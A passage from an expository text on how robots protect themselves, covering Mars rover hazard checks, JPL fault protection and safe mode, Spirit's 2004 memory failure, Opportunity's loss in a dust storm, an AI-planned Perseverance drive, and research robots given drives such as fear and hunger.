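These protections use more information about the robot's body than Shakey had. Curiosity records estimates of its position and orientation, and measures how far each wheel has turned and the angles of its steering and suspension. Gyroscopes and accelerometers track its orientation, and visual odometry corrects the position estimate. If the rover loses track of its orientation, it stops, because it could otherwise drive off course into a hazard.

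Some parts of the self-model are crude. When checking for forbidden zones, it can represent the rover as a circle with a radius of 2.5 metres, so the rover may stop even when no wheel is near the edge of a zone. On sol 324, Curiosity stopped because its next step would have taken that circle over the edge of a keep-in zone.

Curiosity's most serious early damage was to its wheels, whose condition was not part of its self-model. On sol 490, after only 4.6 kilometres, the team discovered holes and tears that threatened the mission. All six wheels had been turning at preset speeds, so when one met a small, sharp rock, the others forced it onto the point. No sensor measured damage to the wheel skin or how far the rover had sunk, so the rover could not stop automatically when either passed a limit. People judge sinking from pictures.

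The team changed the routes and added software that calculates how fast each wheel should turn from the suspension angles and the rover's rate of tilt. When one wheel climbs a rock, the others slow down. Wheel damage has since accumulated more slowly, but drives take about 10 per cent longer. The software doesn't measure the damage, so the team photographs the wheels every 500 metres.

### Will the body clear the ground?

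Perseverance's AutoNav also predicts whether the rover's underside, or belly pan, will clear the rocks along a path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, describes how AutoNav allows for slip. A table in the software lists the rover's expected slip at each angle of tilt. AutoNav uses this table to calculate a box around each wheel that covers everywhere the wheel could end up after a short distance, normally a metre. It then uses the boxes to check how far a wheel might drop and how much room the belly pan would have.

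As a simplified example, suppose the belly pan is 60 centimetres above level ground and the path crosses a rock 35 centimetres high, leaving 25 centimetres of clearance. If the wheels on both sides could slip into ruts 5 centimetres deep, the worst-case clearance is 20 centimetres. The rover would accept this path if its minimum clearance were 20 centimetres, but not if it were 25. More predicted slip makes the boxes larger and more likely to include a hole, so a path can fail the check even though the rock and the rover's body are the same.

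The self-model needed here has to include the height of the rover's belly, the arrangement of its wheels, and how its body moves when the wheels rise or fall. A single point for the robot's position, like Shakey's AT, would not be enough.

Perseverance also keeps an estimate of its position error, much as Shakey did with DAT, but uses it differently. As the error grows, the software expands the forbidden areas on its map and shrinks the safe ones. Eventually no path is acceptable and the drive ends. This is the closest the navigation software comes to a drive in the motivational sense. JPL has developed a remedy similar to Shakey's landmark fix. The rover compares a panorama with an orbital map, which reduces the error to 1 or 2 metres.

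### Perseverance's autonomy reaches its limits

NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. It had covered 45.22 kilometres, more than 90 per cent of that using AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). That share probably includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain without choosing its own path. In Verma and colleagues' figures up to September 2024, AutoNav steered around hazards itself on 75 per cent of the distance, and the share reaches 91 per cent only when the mapping-only drives are included. The rover's longest drive in a single Martian day was 411.7 metres, in June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

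In the spring of 2024, the rover entered rocky ground where AutoNav repeatedly found no acceptable path with the cautious settings that had worked for three years. For two months, people planned the drives instead, and only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. Those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for drives with AutoNav.

The team reviewed the settings and concluded that several were stricter than necessary. It reduced the required belly clearance from 25 to 20 centimetres after confirming that the rover didn't need the extra margin. It also doubled the limit on average motor current from 1 to 2 amps and raised the steepest tilt AutoNav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees. When the rover reached the slopes of the crater rim that August, two drives stopped because AutoNav found no path. The team then ran thousands of simulations before raising the planning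 limit to 24 degrees.

It did not change the separate limit of 25 degrees at which the rover stops regardless of the plan, but the margin between the two limits shrank from 9 degrees to 1. This was sensible because the rover would still stop if the prediction was wrong.

The change stopped Perseverance from reporting that it had no path, but four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because of slip. The team then prepared slip tables for different kinds of ground, so that it could raise the slip limit from 60 to 80 per cent on steep, sandy slopes with few obstacles. A wheel that slips there wastes time but is less likely to slide into a rock.

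### When the protective response does the damage

Perseverance's steering motors began to stall in 2023, when the wheels pushed against mostly buried rocks that wouldn't move. Stopping the stalled motors caused wear, even though stopping a stalled motor is an obvious way to protect it.

The rover has fewer electronic channels for its brakes than Curiosity, so the brakes on its wheel and steering motors work in pairs. If one motor stalled, its brake couldn't close until the other motor in the pair had stopped too. Until then, the software held the stalled motor only weakly, so the tension built up against the rock pushed it backwards, and the brake closed while the motor was still spinning. This can damage both the brake and the motor, so JPL allows each motor only five such events in the whole mission. By sol 1052, one steering motor had had three, all within 156 sols.

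JPL stopped driving for two weeks and solved the problem by changing nine settings so that the check for prolonged high current would normally trip before the stall check. The high-current check slows the motor under active control and holds it until the brake closes. Later faults of this kind ended without the harmful braking.

The problem came from the software's model rather than from a limit being too tight or too loose. The software responded to the right danger but wrongly predicted what would happen next, because its model didn't allow for the paired brakes. The motors seem able to last much longer. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* reports that tests on Earth have certified the wheel actuators for at least another 60 kilometres, with brake tests still under way.

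### Protecting the arm and drill

Perseverance's drill presses two stabilisers against a rock with a force of 350 newtons, about the weight of 36 kilograms on Earth, before it grinds the surface. The rock can crack or shift, and the stabilisers or even the whole rover can slip. NASA's *Ensuring Robotic Arm Safety During Abrasions* describes three of the checks that run during this work:

- A sensor near the end of the arm measures forces and twisting loads, which must stay within what the hardware can bear.
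- The force along the drill bit must stay within its own range. Together with the arm sensor, this shows how the load is divided between the bit and the stabilisers.
- The rover's tilt must not change by more than a set amount while the arm is working.

If any of these checks trips, the software blocks further arm movements that might make things worse. People usually examine the data the next day and decide what to do.

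The force check depends on an accurate sensor. On sol 521, the arm stopped because the sensor read 93 newtons more than the weight of the tools could explain, as if the arm had hit something, but pictures showed that it was touching nothing. The sensor had drifted since its calibration on Earth, it was colder than the calibration covered, and a large temperature difference between it and the tools added a real internal load. The team recalibrated the sensor on Mars, using the known weight of the tools in different positions and at different temperatures. The limit itself was reasonable, and raising it would have hidden the problem and weakened the protection against real collisions.

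The team relaxes checks where a mistake would mainly waste time. When choosing a place to grind, it used to allow for drill position errors of up to three standard deviations, which covers 99.7 per cent of cases. It now allows for 1.5, or 87 per cent, in checks that affect only whether the result will be useful. It kept three for anything that could make the arm hit the ground. Together with faster planning tools, this change removed one of the three planning cycles that each abrasion needed, and the next six abrasions caused no unnecessary faults.

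### Drives planned by a generative AI model

In December 2025, JPL used Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, to draw waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives near the rim of Jezero Crater, 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The model analysed the same orbital images and slope data that human planners use, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous route.

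Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the language the rover planners use.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL said this was to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Such a simulation can catch a command the rover can't carry out or a slope that would exceed its limits, but not a rock that is missing from the terrain data. The best orbital images have a resolution of only about 25 centimetres per pixel, which is too coarse to show many of the small, sharp rocks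 that damaged Curiosity's wheels.

The rover still had to handle such details itself. JPL's animation of the second drive shows Perseverance evaluating several possible paths as it goes, so the AI model replaced the people who draw the waypoints, while the rover kept running its own hazard checks. Two successful drives are too few to show whether the model's routes are as safe as the ones people draw.

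## Mars rovers in trouble: power, heat and safe mode

When a drive check stops Perseverance's wheels, the rover still has power, a working computer and a radio link. Failures in those systems fall to fault protection, the hardware and software that let a spacecraft detect a failure and respond without waiting for people. Fault protection often puts the spacecraft into safe mode, in which it stops most activity and waits for instructions. The main dangers to a waiting rover are a flat battery and the cold, and protecting it from one can make the other worse.

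### From a bad reading to a safe state

Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, describes methods that are common to most of the laboratory's missions. In outline, they work like this:

1. Monitor: a small program compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a preset threshold.
2. Confirm: the program counts how many bad readings it gets in a row, and requests a response only when the count passes a set number.
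3. Isolate: the response disconnects the part that may have failed, so that it can't harm the rest.
4. Respond: the software switches to a backup part or puts the whole spacecraft into a safe state.
5. Report: the spacecraft logs what it detected and did, and sends the log to Earth.

Morgan's example is Cassini, a probe that orbited Saturn and got its electricity from three generators. If one generator short-circuits, the voltage drops across the whole spacecraft. The power system confirms the drop, isolates all three generators and turns off all nonessential devices. Once the voltage recovers, the power system turns on the essential devices, including the main computer, and sets a flag to record the event. The computer finds the flag, reconnects the generators that still work and starts safe mode. The power system has to act first because the computer may have lost power too.

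The confirmation step reduces false alarms but delays the response to real faults. In February 2009, the computer on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter restarted unexpectedly, and JPL suggested that a cosmic ray might have caused a false voltage reading lasting 9 millionths of a second. A monitor that took ten readings a second and needed five bad ones in a row would ignore such a brief error, but it would also take about half a second to respond to a real fault.

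Curiosity's flight software has more than 1,000 monitors but only 39 responses, according to *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine* (Benowitz, 2014), so many different faults must trigger the same response. Like Ashby's simplified models, the software merges states that an engineer would want to tell apart, and people make the finer distinctions. Morgan writes that JPL's general rule is for people to diagnose the failure and return the spacecraft to normal, even when the software has already dealt with the immediate danger. The experimental probe Deep Space 1, which could diagnose some of its own faults, was an exception.

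### What safe mode protects first

Safe mode is the general-purpose response, for conditions that have no more specific one. Morgan gives the usual priorities of fault protection in this order:

1. Protect the functions the spacecraft can't do without.
2. Protect its performance and its consumables, such as fuel.
3. Disrupt planned activities as little as possible.
4. Make recovery simple for people, which includes sending them data.

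On a probe like Cassini, safe mode cancels the commands the spacecraft was carrying out and turns off the science instruments and other nonessential devices. The main computer, radio and temperature controls stay on. The spacecraft turns to an orientation that keeps it from overheating or freezing, and switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and doesn't need accurate pointing but carries data slowly. After its 2009 restart, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter transmitted at 40 bits per second. A one-megabyte picture would take more than two days to send at that rate. Later on the day of the restart, the team commanded a rate more than 10,000 times as high, which would cut the time to about 20 seconds.

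A timer can trigger a response when commands stop arriving. Cassini's timer counted down from several days, and every command from Earth reset it. When it reached zero, the software responded as if the spacecraft could no longer receive commands. It ran safe mode and waited 15 hours for a signal. Then it swapped one piece of radio equipment after another for its backup, waiting five to seven hours after each change, and finally switched to the other main computer and started again. Only this response could repeat forever, because the others were designed to stop after their last step so that a false alarm couldn't keep them running.

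When an event can happen only once, such as a planetary encounter, engineers require the spacecraft to complete it even if that puts the spacecraft's survival at risk. Operators can also switch off individual monitors and responses.

Morgan also lists some limits. The designers assume only one fault happens at a time, and they usually don't require the software to protect against its own design errors. Spirit's failure in 2004 began with a design error.

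### Heaters, clocks and software

Some of a rover's protections work without information about the whole vehicle. A thermostatic heater switches on when one part gets too cold, whatever the state of the battery. On Spirit and Opportunity, the battery charger had its own circuit to disconnect the batteries before they drained completely. When these rovers slept, the computer, the radio receiver and most other electronics were off, but a clock connected directly to the batteries kept running and woke the computer for scheduled radio sessions. Each rover also woke every morning when the current from its solar panels first reached 2 amps.

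Software can weigh these needs against each other. Suppose a battery has 200 watt-hours left at dusk, the night lasts 12 hours, and a heater needs 20 watts to keep a part at a comfortable temperature. A thermostat would drain the battery in 10 hours. A program that accounted for the charge and the time until dawn could limit the heater to 15 watts, so the part would get colder but the charge would last more than 13 hours.

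On the real rovers, people made many of these trade-offs when they planned each day's activities. The choices were complicated because running the electronics uses charge but also produces heat.

### Spirit's restarts, sol by sol

Spirit landed on 4 January 2004 and worked well until its eighteenth sol, 21 January. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the failure to the software that managed files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, this software built an index in working memory of the files in flash. Deleted files kept their entries in the index, so a folder that had once held 1,000 files and now held ten still took up the index space of 1,000.

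Spirit had collected many files during its flight to Mars, and it added more every sol. Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the file index grow until it had used all the free working memory. The other made a program freeze instead of reporting an error when it couldn't get more memory.

| Sol | On the rover | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Memory runs out three times, and the computer resets each time. | The signal stops 14 minutes early, and the team blames the weather at the Australian ground station. |
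| 19 | Memory runs out during start-up, so the resets begin to repeat. | An orbiter picks up just over two minutes of signal with no data in it. |
| 20 | The computer can't shut down, and the battery loses charge. | The first useful data show many resets, a warm rover and a low battery. |
| 21 | The charger disconnects the batteries before dawn, and sunlight wakes the rover. | The team gets the computer to start without flash memory, then shuts it down. |

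The resets were protective. A monitoring program continuously checked for frozen programs and restarted the computer when it found one. If the error came back during start-up, the software delayed the next reset to give people time to intervene. The first two delays were 15 minutes each and the third was an hour, and then the pattern repeated, for an average of two resets an hour. The computer also alternated between two copies of its software in case one was damaged, but this didn't help because both copies built the same oversized index. Spirit restarted more than 130 times before the team regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

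The frozen program also kept the rover awake. Only one program at a time could use certain parts of the file system, and the frozen program still held the lock on them. The shutdown procedure waited for the file system to become idle before turning off the computer, so the computer stayed on. On sol 20, the team commanded a shutdown to save the battery, and the rover's signal stopped on time. Fifty minutes later, the team told the rover to send a "beep", a short radio signal that carries no data. The beep arrived, which showed that the rover was still awake.

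That night, the software detected the low battery and started a shutdown, but this shutdown used the same procedure and also failed. Sometime between 4:28 and 6:15 in the morning, local solar time, a circuit in the charger disconnected the batteries and the electronics finally went off. At 8:57, power from the solar panels turned the rover back on.

The team had a command for starting the computer in what it called crippled mode. The hardware handled this command without the software, and set a marker that made the computer skip the flash memory the next time it started and create a small, empty file system in working memory instead. The team sent the command repeatedly that morning, restarted the computer, and at 12:20 ordered it to shut down for 24 hours. This time two beeps the team had commanded did not arrive, which meant the rover was asleep.

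The marker disappeared whenever the power went off, so engineers had to intervene again each morning. On sol 27, they deleted old files from the flight to Mars and found that Spirit could start normally. They erased the flash memory completely on sol 32, and the rover resumed its science the next sol.

### How the protection made things worse

The first resets, on sol 18, were reasonable because they gave the rover hours of working time between failures. But from sol 19 onwards, starting up was enough to use up the memory, so each reset recreated the condition that had caused it. The resets also cut off transmissions and erased the record of where the main antenna was pointing, so the rover could not aim it for the next session. The software treated this as a radio fault and switched to a slower data rate, which confused the team because a reset alone would not have changed the rate.

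The shutdown procedure's wait for the file system to finish endangered the rover more. Waiting is a sensible precaution, presumably because cutting the power in the middle of a change can damage files, but this wait had no time limit, so it could continue while the battery drained.

The charger's circuit could protect the batteries when the software could not, because it didn't depend on the files or on any other program. But once the Sun came up, the computer started with the same index, and without help from Earth the rover would probably have drained its batteries again. Oberg (2005), in *Martian Robot Update*, uses Spirit to illustrate that robots follow literal instructions "even if it kills them". That describes the software better than the charger, which protected the batteries by following an equally literal instruction.

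In April 2004, JPL sent both rovers new software that removed the index entries of deleted files. It also made the computer enter crippled mode automatically after several resets, limited how long a shutdown could wait, and used the alarm clock hardware to cut the power if the shutdown still failed. The engineers decided against capping the memory for the index because nobody had tested what the software would do when it reached the cap, and thorough tests would have delayed the other improvements. In hindsight, Reeves and Neilson call the cap the correct solution. Instead, people monitored the free memory, normally more than 4 megabytes, and stopped all activities if it fell to 800 kilobytes.

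The rover's survival had in effect depended on free memory, but nobody was monitoring it. The rover sent readings of it to Earth in a format that the team's usual tools didn't process. A test before the landing had also recorded the decline in free memory, but nobody had examined the data. Similarly, Shakey's detailed record of itself left out the battery.

### Opportunity and the dust storm

A dust storm caused Opportunity's last emergency. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter detected the storm on 30 May 2018, and it soon spread over the rover. By 6 June, the rover's power had fallen so far that it had to switch to minimal operations. The last transmission arrived on 10 June. It showed a rover temperature of about −29°C and an atmospheric opacity of 10.8, according to JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018).

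Scientists call this opacity tau (τ). With the Sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is

e^(−τ)

At Opportunity's site, τ was usually about 0.5, which lets through 61 per cent of direct sunlight. The rover had survived a storm in 2007 with a τ of more than 5.5, which lets through less than half a per cent. A τ of 10.8 lets through about 0.002 per cent. Solar panels also collect light that the dust scatters, so their power falls by less than the direct sunlight does, but JPL's engineers estimated that the rover couldn't recharge until τ fell below 2.

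On 12 June, the team tried to contact the rover and got no reply. It assumed that the batteries had dropped below 24 volts and triggered one of three faults that JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) describes:

- In a low-power fault, the rover turns off everything except its clock. The clock wakes the computer from time to time to check the charge, and if there isn't enough, the computer goes back to sleep.
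- In a clock fault, the rover no longer has the correct time, so it can't keep to its schedule of radio sessions. It can estimate the time from signs such as an increase in sunlight.
- In an "uploss" fault, the rover has received nothing from Earth for a long time. It checks its radio equipment and tries different ways of making contact, much as Cassini did when its timer ran out.

One fault could cause another. The rover's clock ran on the batteries, so if they drained completely, the rover would lose track of the time. It might then transmit when nobody expected a signal, so JPL's radio scientists recorded everything they received from Mars during most of the rover's daylight hours.

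The storm also helped, because its dust absorbed heat and kept the nights from getting so cold. An analysis in June suggested that the electronics and batteries would stay warm enough to work. As the skies cleared, the team planned a period of more intensive attempts to contact the rover. The project manager, John Callas, said in JPL's *Update on Opportunity Rover Recovery Efforts* that if the rover was still silent after 45 days, it had probably suffered a fault it would not recover from. The team kept trying until February 2019, and nobody has established which fault ended the mission.

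### "My battery is low and it's getting dark"

The words that many people believe were Opportunity's last, "My battery is low and it's getting dark", were written by Jacob Margolis, a science reporter in Los Angeles. He posted on Twitter on 12 February 2019 that the rover's last message was "basically" this. The fact-checking site Snopes also traced the line to him. His posts got about 173,000 likes in four days. The sentence spread without the word "basically", and the New York Daily News reported it as fact.

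In *How A Tweet About The Mars Rover Dying Blew Up*, Margolis (2019) explains that he was paraphrasing two members of the rover team. Abigail Fraeman, the deputy project scientist, told him that the transmission "basically said we had no power left". Callas added that it showed an extremely dark sky, like night in the daytime. Both scientists were themselves summarising engineering data.

Both halves of the sentence correspond to something the rover measured. The battery reading was low, and a τ of 10.8 meant that hardly any direct sunlight was getting through. But the sky was already about as dark as at night, so "getting dark" was inaccurate. The word "my" and the plaintive tone were also additions. On the day the transmission arrived in June, JPL called it a positive sign because the battery still had enough charge to communicate. The sad reading of the same data came in February, after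 eight months of silence.

A low battery voltage could trigger the rover's low-power fault, so the voltage was part of its self-model. The figure for τ mainly helped people on Earth judge how bad the storm was, although the current from the solar panels affected when the rover woke.

### Curiosity and Perseverance

Dust storms threaten the two later rovers much less, because their electricity comes from the heat of decaying plutonium. Curiosity's generator can't cover peak demand, so the rover also has two batteries, which it recharges several times a day.

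On 27 February 2013, errors in Curiosity's flash memory kept its main computer from turning off to recharge, according to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*. A flash memory problem had also kept Spirit from going to sleep nine years earlier, but in Curiosity's case the memory itself was producing errors that the computer could not correct. Controllers on Earth ordered Curiosity to switch to its second computer, and the switch put the rover in safe mode for two days.

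Curiosity entered safe mode again on 16 March 2013, this time without a command from Earth. JPL's *New Curiosity 'Safe Mode' Status Expected to be Brief* (2013) explains that a command file had failed a size check because a software bug had attached an unrelated file to it. The extra file was harmless, and the team planned to delete it. The check compared only sizes, so it could not distinguish a harmless addition from a corrupted command that might damage the rover, and losing a few days of science was better than taking that risk.

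Curiosity entered safe mode three times in 2013 and then not again until 2 July 2016 (Webster 2016, *Curiosity rover enters precautionary safe mode*). The preliminary explanation for the 2016 entry was a mismatch between the camera software and the data-processing software in the main computer. At least two of these four entries began with software problems, not with a low battery or extreme temperature.

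Perseverance had a more serious problem in 2026. One of the radios it uses to send data through Mars orbiters regularly signals to the main computer that it is working. On 30 October the signal stopped, and the fault protection put the rover in safe mode (David, 2026, *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*). The backup radio was transmitting at only about half its expected power, so engineers shut down both radios. This left the rover with a much slower direct link to Earth, and its science work stopped. The team hoped to resume that work by the end of November (Wall, 2026, *Trouble at Mars*), and NASA (2026) announced on 8 December that the rover had returned to science operations.

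Everyday power management has become slightly more automatic. Engineers allow extra time for each task in a day's plan, and Curiosity used to stay awake until that time ran out. Since 2025 it has been able to go to sleep when it finishes early. If the rover used 150 watts awake and 20 asleep, going to sleep 20 minutes early would save about 43 watt-hours, which the generator wouldn't have to replace before the next day's work.

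People still manage the rover's long-term upkeep. Nash and Chiu (2026) report that changes to Perseverance's driving between September 2024 and December 2025 reduced energy use and wear on the wheel motors. In late 2025, the team was also assessing the rover's parts to estimate how long the mission could last, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025).

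### Is any of this a drive?

A rover's internal readings can override its other goals as completely as hunger can in an animal. When Opportunity's voltage fell below its limit, the rover stopped searching for signs of ancient water and saved power instead. Safe mode is also a form of homeostasis, since it keeps charge and temperature within the range the rover needs.

A drive grows stronger as the deficit grows, but these responses mostly don't. Opportunity's low-power fault turned off the same equipment at 23.9 volts as it would have at 22. A series of thresholds can partly approximate a gradual change. For example, Spirit's software tried to shut the rover down at one level of charge, and the charger disconnected the batteries at a lower one. But each step was fixed in advance, and neither involved comparing an observation's value with the charge it would use.

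Safe mode is a protective reflex with many steps, by the definitions used for the simpler robots. It requires a self-model of voltages, temperatures, error counts and the time, but the rover does not have to predict what will happen to it. This classification does not settle whether safe mode resembles fear.

Most of the graded weighing happens on Earth. As the storm grew in June 2018, Opportunity's team cut its activities, checked its charge more closely and asked for more antenna time. If we count the rover and its team as one system, that system has something much like a drive, with the people supplying the growing urgency. This works only while the two can communicate, so once Opportunity went silent, it had only its fixed responses left.

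A built-in self-preservation drive would probably not have saved Opportunity, because the rover had no charger to go to and could do nothing during the storm to get more sunlight.

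## Robots given hunger, fear and comfort on purpose

Opportunity had no internal signal that grew stronger as its battery drained. Since the 1990s, several research groups have built such signals into robots and named them after animal states such as hunger, fear and comfort. They usually reason that emotions help animals survive, so something similar should help a machine. The obvious test is to run the same robot with and without the signal, but only some groups did.

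### How to compute a drive

The American psychologist Clark Hull argued in 1943 that animals learn whatever reduces their drives. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, describe how engineers turn this idea into arithmetic. Each internal variable h has a set point h*, and its drive is the distance between the two. The simplest way to get an overall drive D is to add up these distances, each with a weight θ for its importance:

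D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂* − h₂| + …

In 2011, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin connected drives to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to the most reward. They treated the internal variables as coordinates in a space, with the drive as the distance from the set point. With ordinary straight-line distance and two variables, this gives

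D = √((h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²)

reward = D before the action − D after it

Suppose a robot's battery should be full and its motors should be at 40°C, but the motors have reached 60°C. One percentage point of charge counts as much as one degree. The robot can spend the next few minutes either charging, which adds 10 points, or resting in the shade, which cools the motors by 10 degrees.

| Charge | Drive now | Reward for charging | Reward for cooling | Better action |
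|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.4 | 2.4 | 8.2 | Cooling |
| 80% | 28.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | Either |
| 60% | 44.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 | Charging |

The preferred action changes at 80 per cent because, with straight-line distance, reducing the larger deviation earns more reward. Nobody programmed a threshold there. With the simple sum and equal weights, both actions would earn a reward of 10 in every row, so the robot would have no reason to prefer either. Designers who use the sum can vary the weights instead. Moerland and colleagues describe a design by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto in which the weight depends on the current level and on a priority, which the robot can raise for resources that are hard to obtain.

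Rewarding the change in the drive also prevents a robot from earning extra reward by running its battery down first, as it could if it were rewarded simply for charging. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the robot loses 30 points when the drive rises from 0 to 30 and earns 30 when the drive falls back to 0, so it gains nothing overall. If the program values a later reward at 90 per cent of an immediate one, the robot ends up 3 points worse off.

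The formula gives no extra penalty for an empty battery, though. With the motors at the right temperature, a robot loses one point when its charge falls from 1 per cent to 0, the same as when it falls from 51 to 50, even though it stops running at 0. A designer who wants to keep it running therefore needs a hard limit as well. The learning program also has to use the internal readings as inputs. Otherwise it would learn a single value for driving to the charger, averaged over full and empty batteries.

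### Cog's alarms and Kismet's drives

In the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein started building a humanoid robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was about the size of an adult, with two arms, no legs and hips bolted to a stand. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) described the group's plan to use limit switches, heat sensors, current sensors and strain gauges to keep Cog from destroying its own motors and joints. Its eyes were cameras on delicate mounts, so it would also have an "innate" alarm system to stop it from punching itself in the eye.

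The motors that stuck out from Cog's elbows were especially exposed. The group planned to cover these motors with patches of a sensitive membrane instead of heavy armour, and any contact would set off an alarm. They hoped Cog would quickly learn to keep its elbows out of the way, and intended to program this in if it didn't. The same membrane would cover the fingertips, where contact is often the aim. A gentle touch and a sharp pain would send the same kind of signal, and the central control system would determine whether the hand closed or pulled back.

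Most of this equipment would work as protective reflexes, since a limit switch can stop a joint even if the robot has no drives. The elbow alarm would also teach the robot what to avoid. Dennett added that the designers could copy anything Cog learned this way into its successor as an innate feature.

Kismet, a robot head from the same laboratory, had explicit drives. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, gave it three:

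- The social drive runs from lonely to overwhelmed by people.
- The stimulation drive runs from bored to confused.
- The fatigue drive builds up while the robot is awake and falls while it sleeps.

Each of Kismet's drives is a number between −2,000 and 2,000. The social and stimulation drives climb when nothing happens and fall when the camera detects a face or a moving object. If the movement is too vigorous, the drive falls past its acceptable range and becomes strongly negative. Kismet can do little about this itself, so its drives control its facial expressions, which a person is supposed to respond to.

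In one session, Kismet looked sad until an experimenter gently waved a hand in front of it, which brought its stimulation drive into range and made it look interested. Large, sweeping waves then pushed the drive too far, and Kismet looked increasingly afraid. The experimenter stopped until the expression faded. If nobody intervenes and a drive reaches its limit, Kismet goes into an emergency sleep that returns all its drives to their normal range.

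Kismet's drives therefore regulate how much stimulation people give it, to keep conditions suitable for learning. They don't track its motors or power supply. The emergency sleep works because it resets numbers in a program, which would not help with a flat battery. The sessions show that the feedback loop works and depends on a person, but they don't show that it works better than a simpler design, such as a robot that shuts its eyes whenever something moves too fast.

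### A fear that remembers the worst

In work published between 1998 and 2001, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam built one of the first learning robots with emotions derived from internal variables. As Moerland and colleagues describe it, the robot's hunger rises when it lacks resources, its pain with collisions, its restlessness when it makes no progress, and its temperature with heavy motor use. Low energy produces sadness, high restlessness produces anger, and collisions produce fear. A collision causes less fear when the robot is hungry or restless, so a hungry robot will risk more collisions to find food. The self-driving car proposal ruled out this kind of trade-off.

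The emotions mainly supplied the reward for learning and interrupted the robot's current behaviour when something important happened. Gadanho and Hallam compared their design with a more conventional learning system on a simulated survival task. In *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* (2001), they concluded that emotions were useful because they offered a single way to handle several control problems. This conclusion supports using emotions to make the design tidier at least as much as using them to improve survival.

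Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs, in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, ran a more direct test on Maggie, a wheeled robot at Carlos III University of Madrid. Maggie has drives for energy, boredom, calm and loneliness, and its energy drive follows its real battery level. Its "wellbeing" is 100 minus the sum of these drives. Maggie learns from changes in wellbeing, so its reward is the homeostatic one, with the drives simply added together.

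Two people took turns visiting the robot. Perico always stroked or complimented it, which set its loneliness to zero. Alvaro usually did the same, but in 5 of 37 meetings during learning he hit or insulted it, which added 10 points to its loneliness. A standard learning program averages its experiences, so it would keep approaching Alvaro. For example, if a friendly meeting scores +10 and a harmful one scores −10, his average is still +7.3.

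Castro-González and colleagues therefore had Maggie also record the worst result it had ever had in each situation. When that result fell below −10, the program marked the situation as dangerous, which happened with Alvaro on the 182nd action. From then on, his presence raised Maggie's fear from 0 to 19.9, above every other drive except the one for a nearly empty battery, which could reach 20. Maggie had no programmed response to fear and learned to drive away to its music player or charging station. In a separate experiment, Alvaro chased the robot and left only when he got bored, and Maggie learned to stay still.

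After more than seven hours of learning, the researchers ran one session of about 80 minutes with fear and one without:

| Measure | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing | 87.77 | 86.72 |
| Time with wellbeing above 85 | 65% | 69.5% |
| Time with no pressing need | 72.2% | 78% |
| Interactions with Alvaro | 23 | 0 |
| Harmful interactions | 6 | 0 |

Fear prevented all the harm, but the robot also gave up the 17 interactions in which Alvaro did nothing harmful. Average wellbeing was slightly lower with fear, which Castro-González and colleagues explain by noting that fear is one of the drives in the sum. Each condition had only one session, so the small differences in the first three rows could easily be due to chance.

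The fearless robot also lacked the record of worst results, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fear and memory. A plain rule to leave whenever the worst result in a situation is below −10 would probably have prevented the same harm. Maggie's fear is also always either off or at its maximum. The record is valuable because averages hide rare accidents, and a single serious one could end the work of a robot beyond rescue. But Maggie never deletes an entry, so a few bad meetings in the first hour would make it avoid someone permanently. Castro-González and colleagues compared this to a phobia and planned to make the fear more flexible.

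### Does pleasure help a robot survive?

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, tested several kinds of "pleasure" on Nao, a small humanoid robot. It walked around an arena two metres square, looking for red balls that counted as food and green balls that counted as drink. It had a deficit for each, which grew by 0.4 points a second and fell by 10 points with every "bite". If either deficit reached 100, the robot counted as dead. Starting from deficits of 20, it could last 3 minutes and 20 seconds without food or drink.

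The robot pursued whichever need had the higher motivation:

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α is the level of pleasure. Suppose the robot has a hunger deficit of 50 with no food in sight, and a thirst deficit of 40 with a green ball close by, giving a cue of 1. If α is 0.1, its motivation to drink is 44, which is below 50, so it looks for food. If α is 0.35, its motivation to drink rises to 54 and it drinks first. More pleasure therefore makes the robot respond more to what is in front of it.

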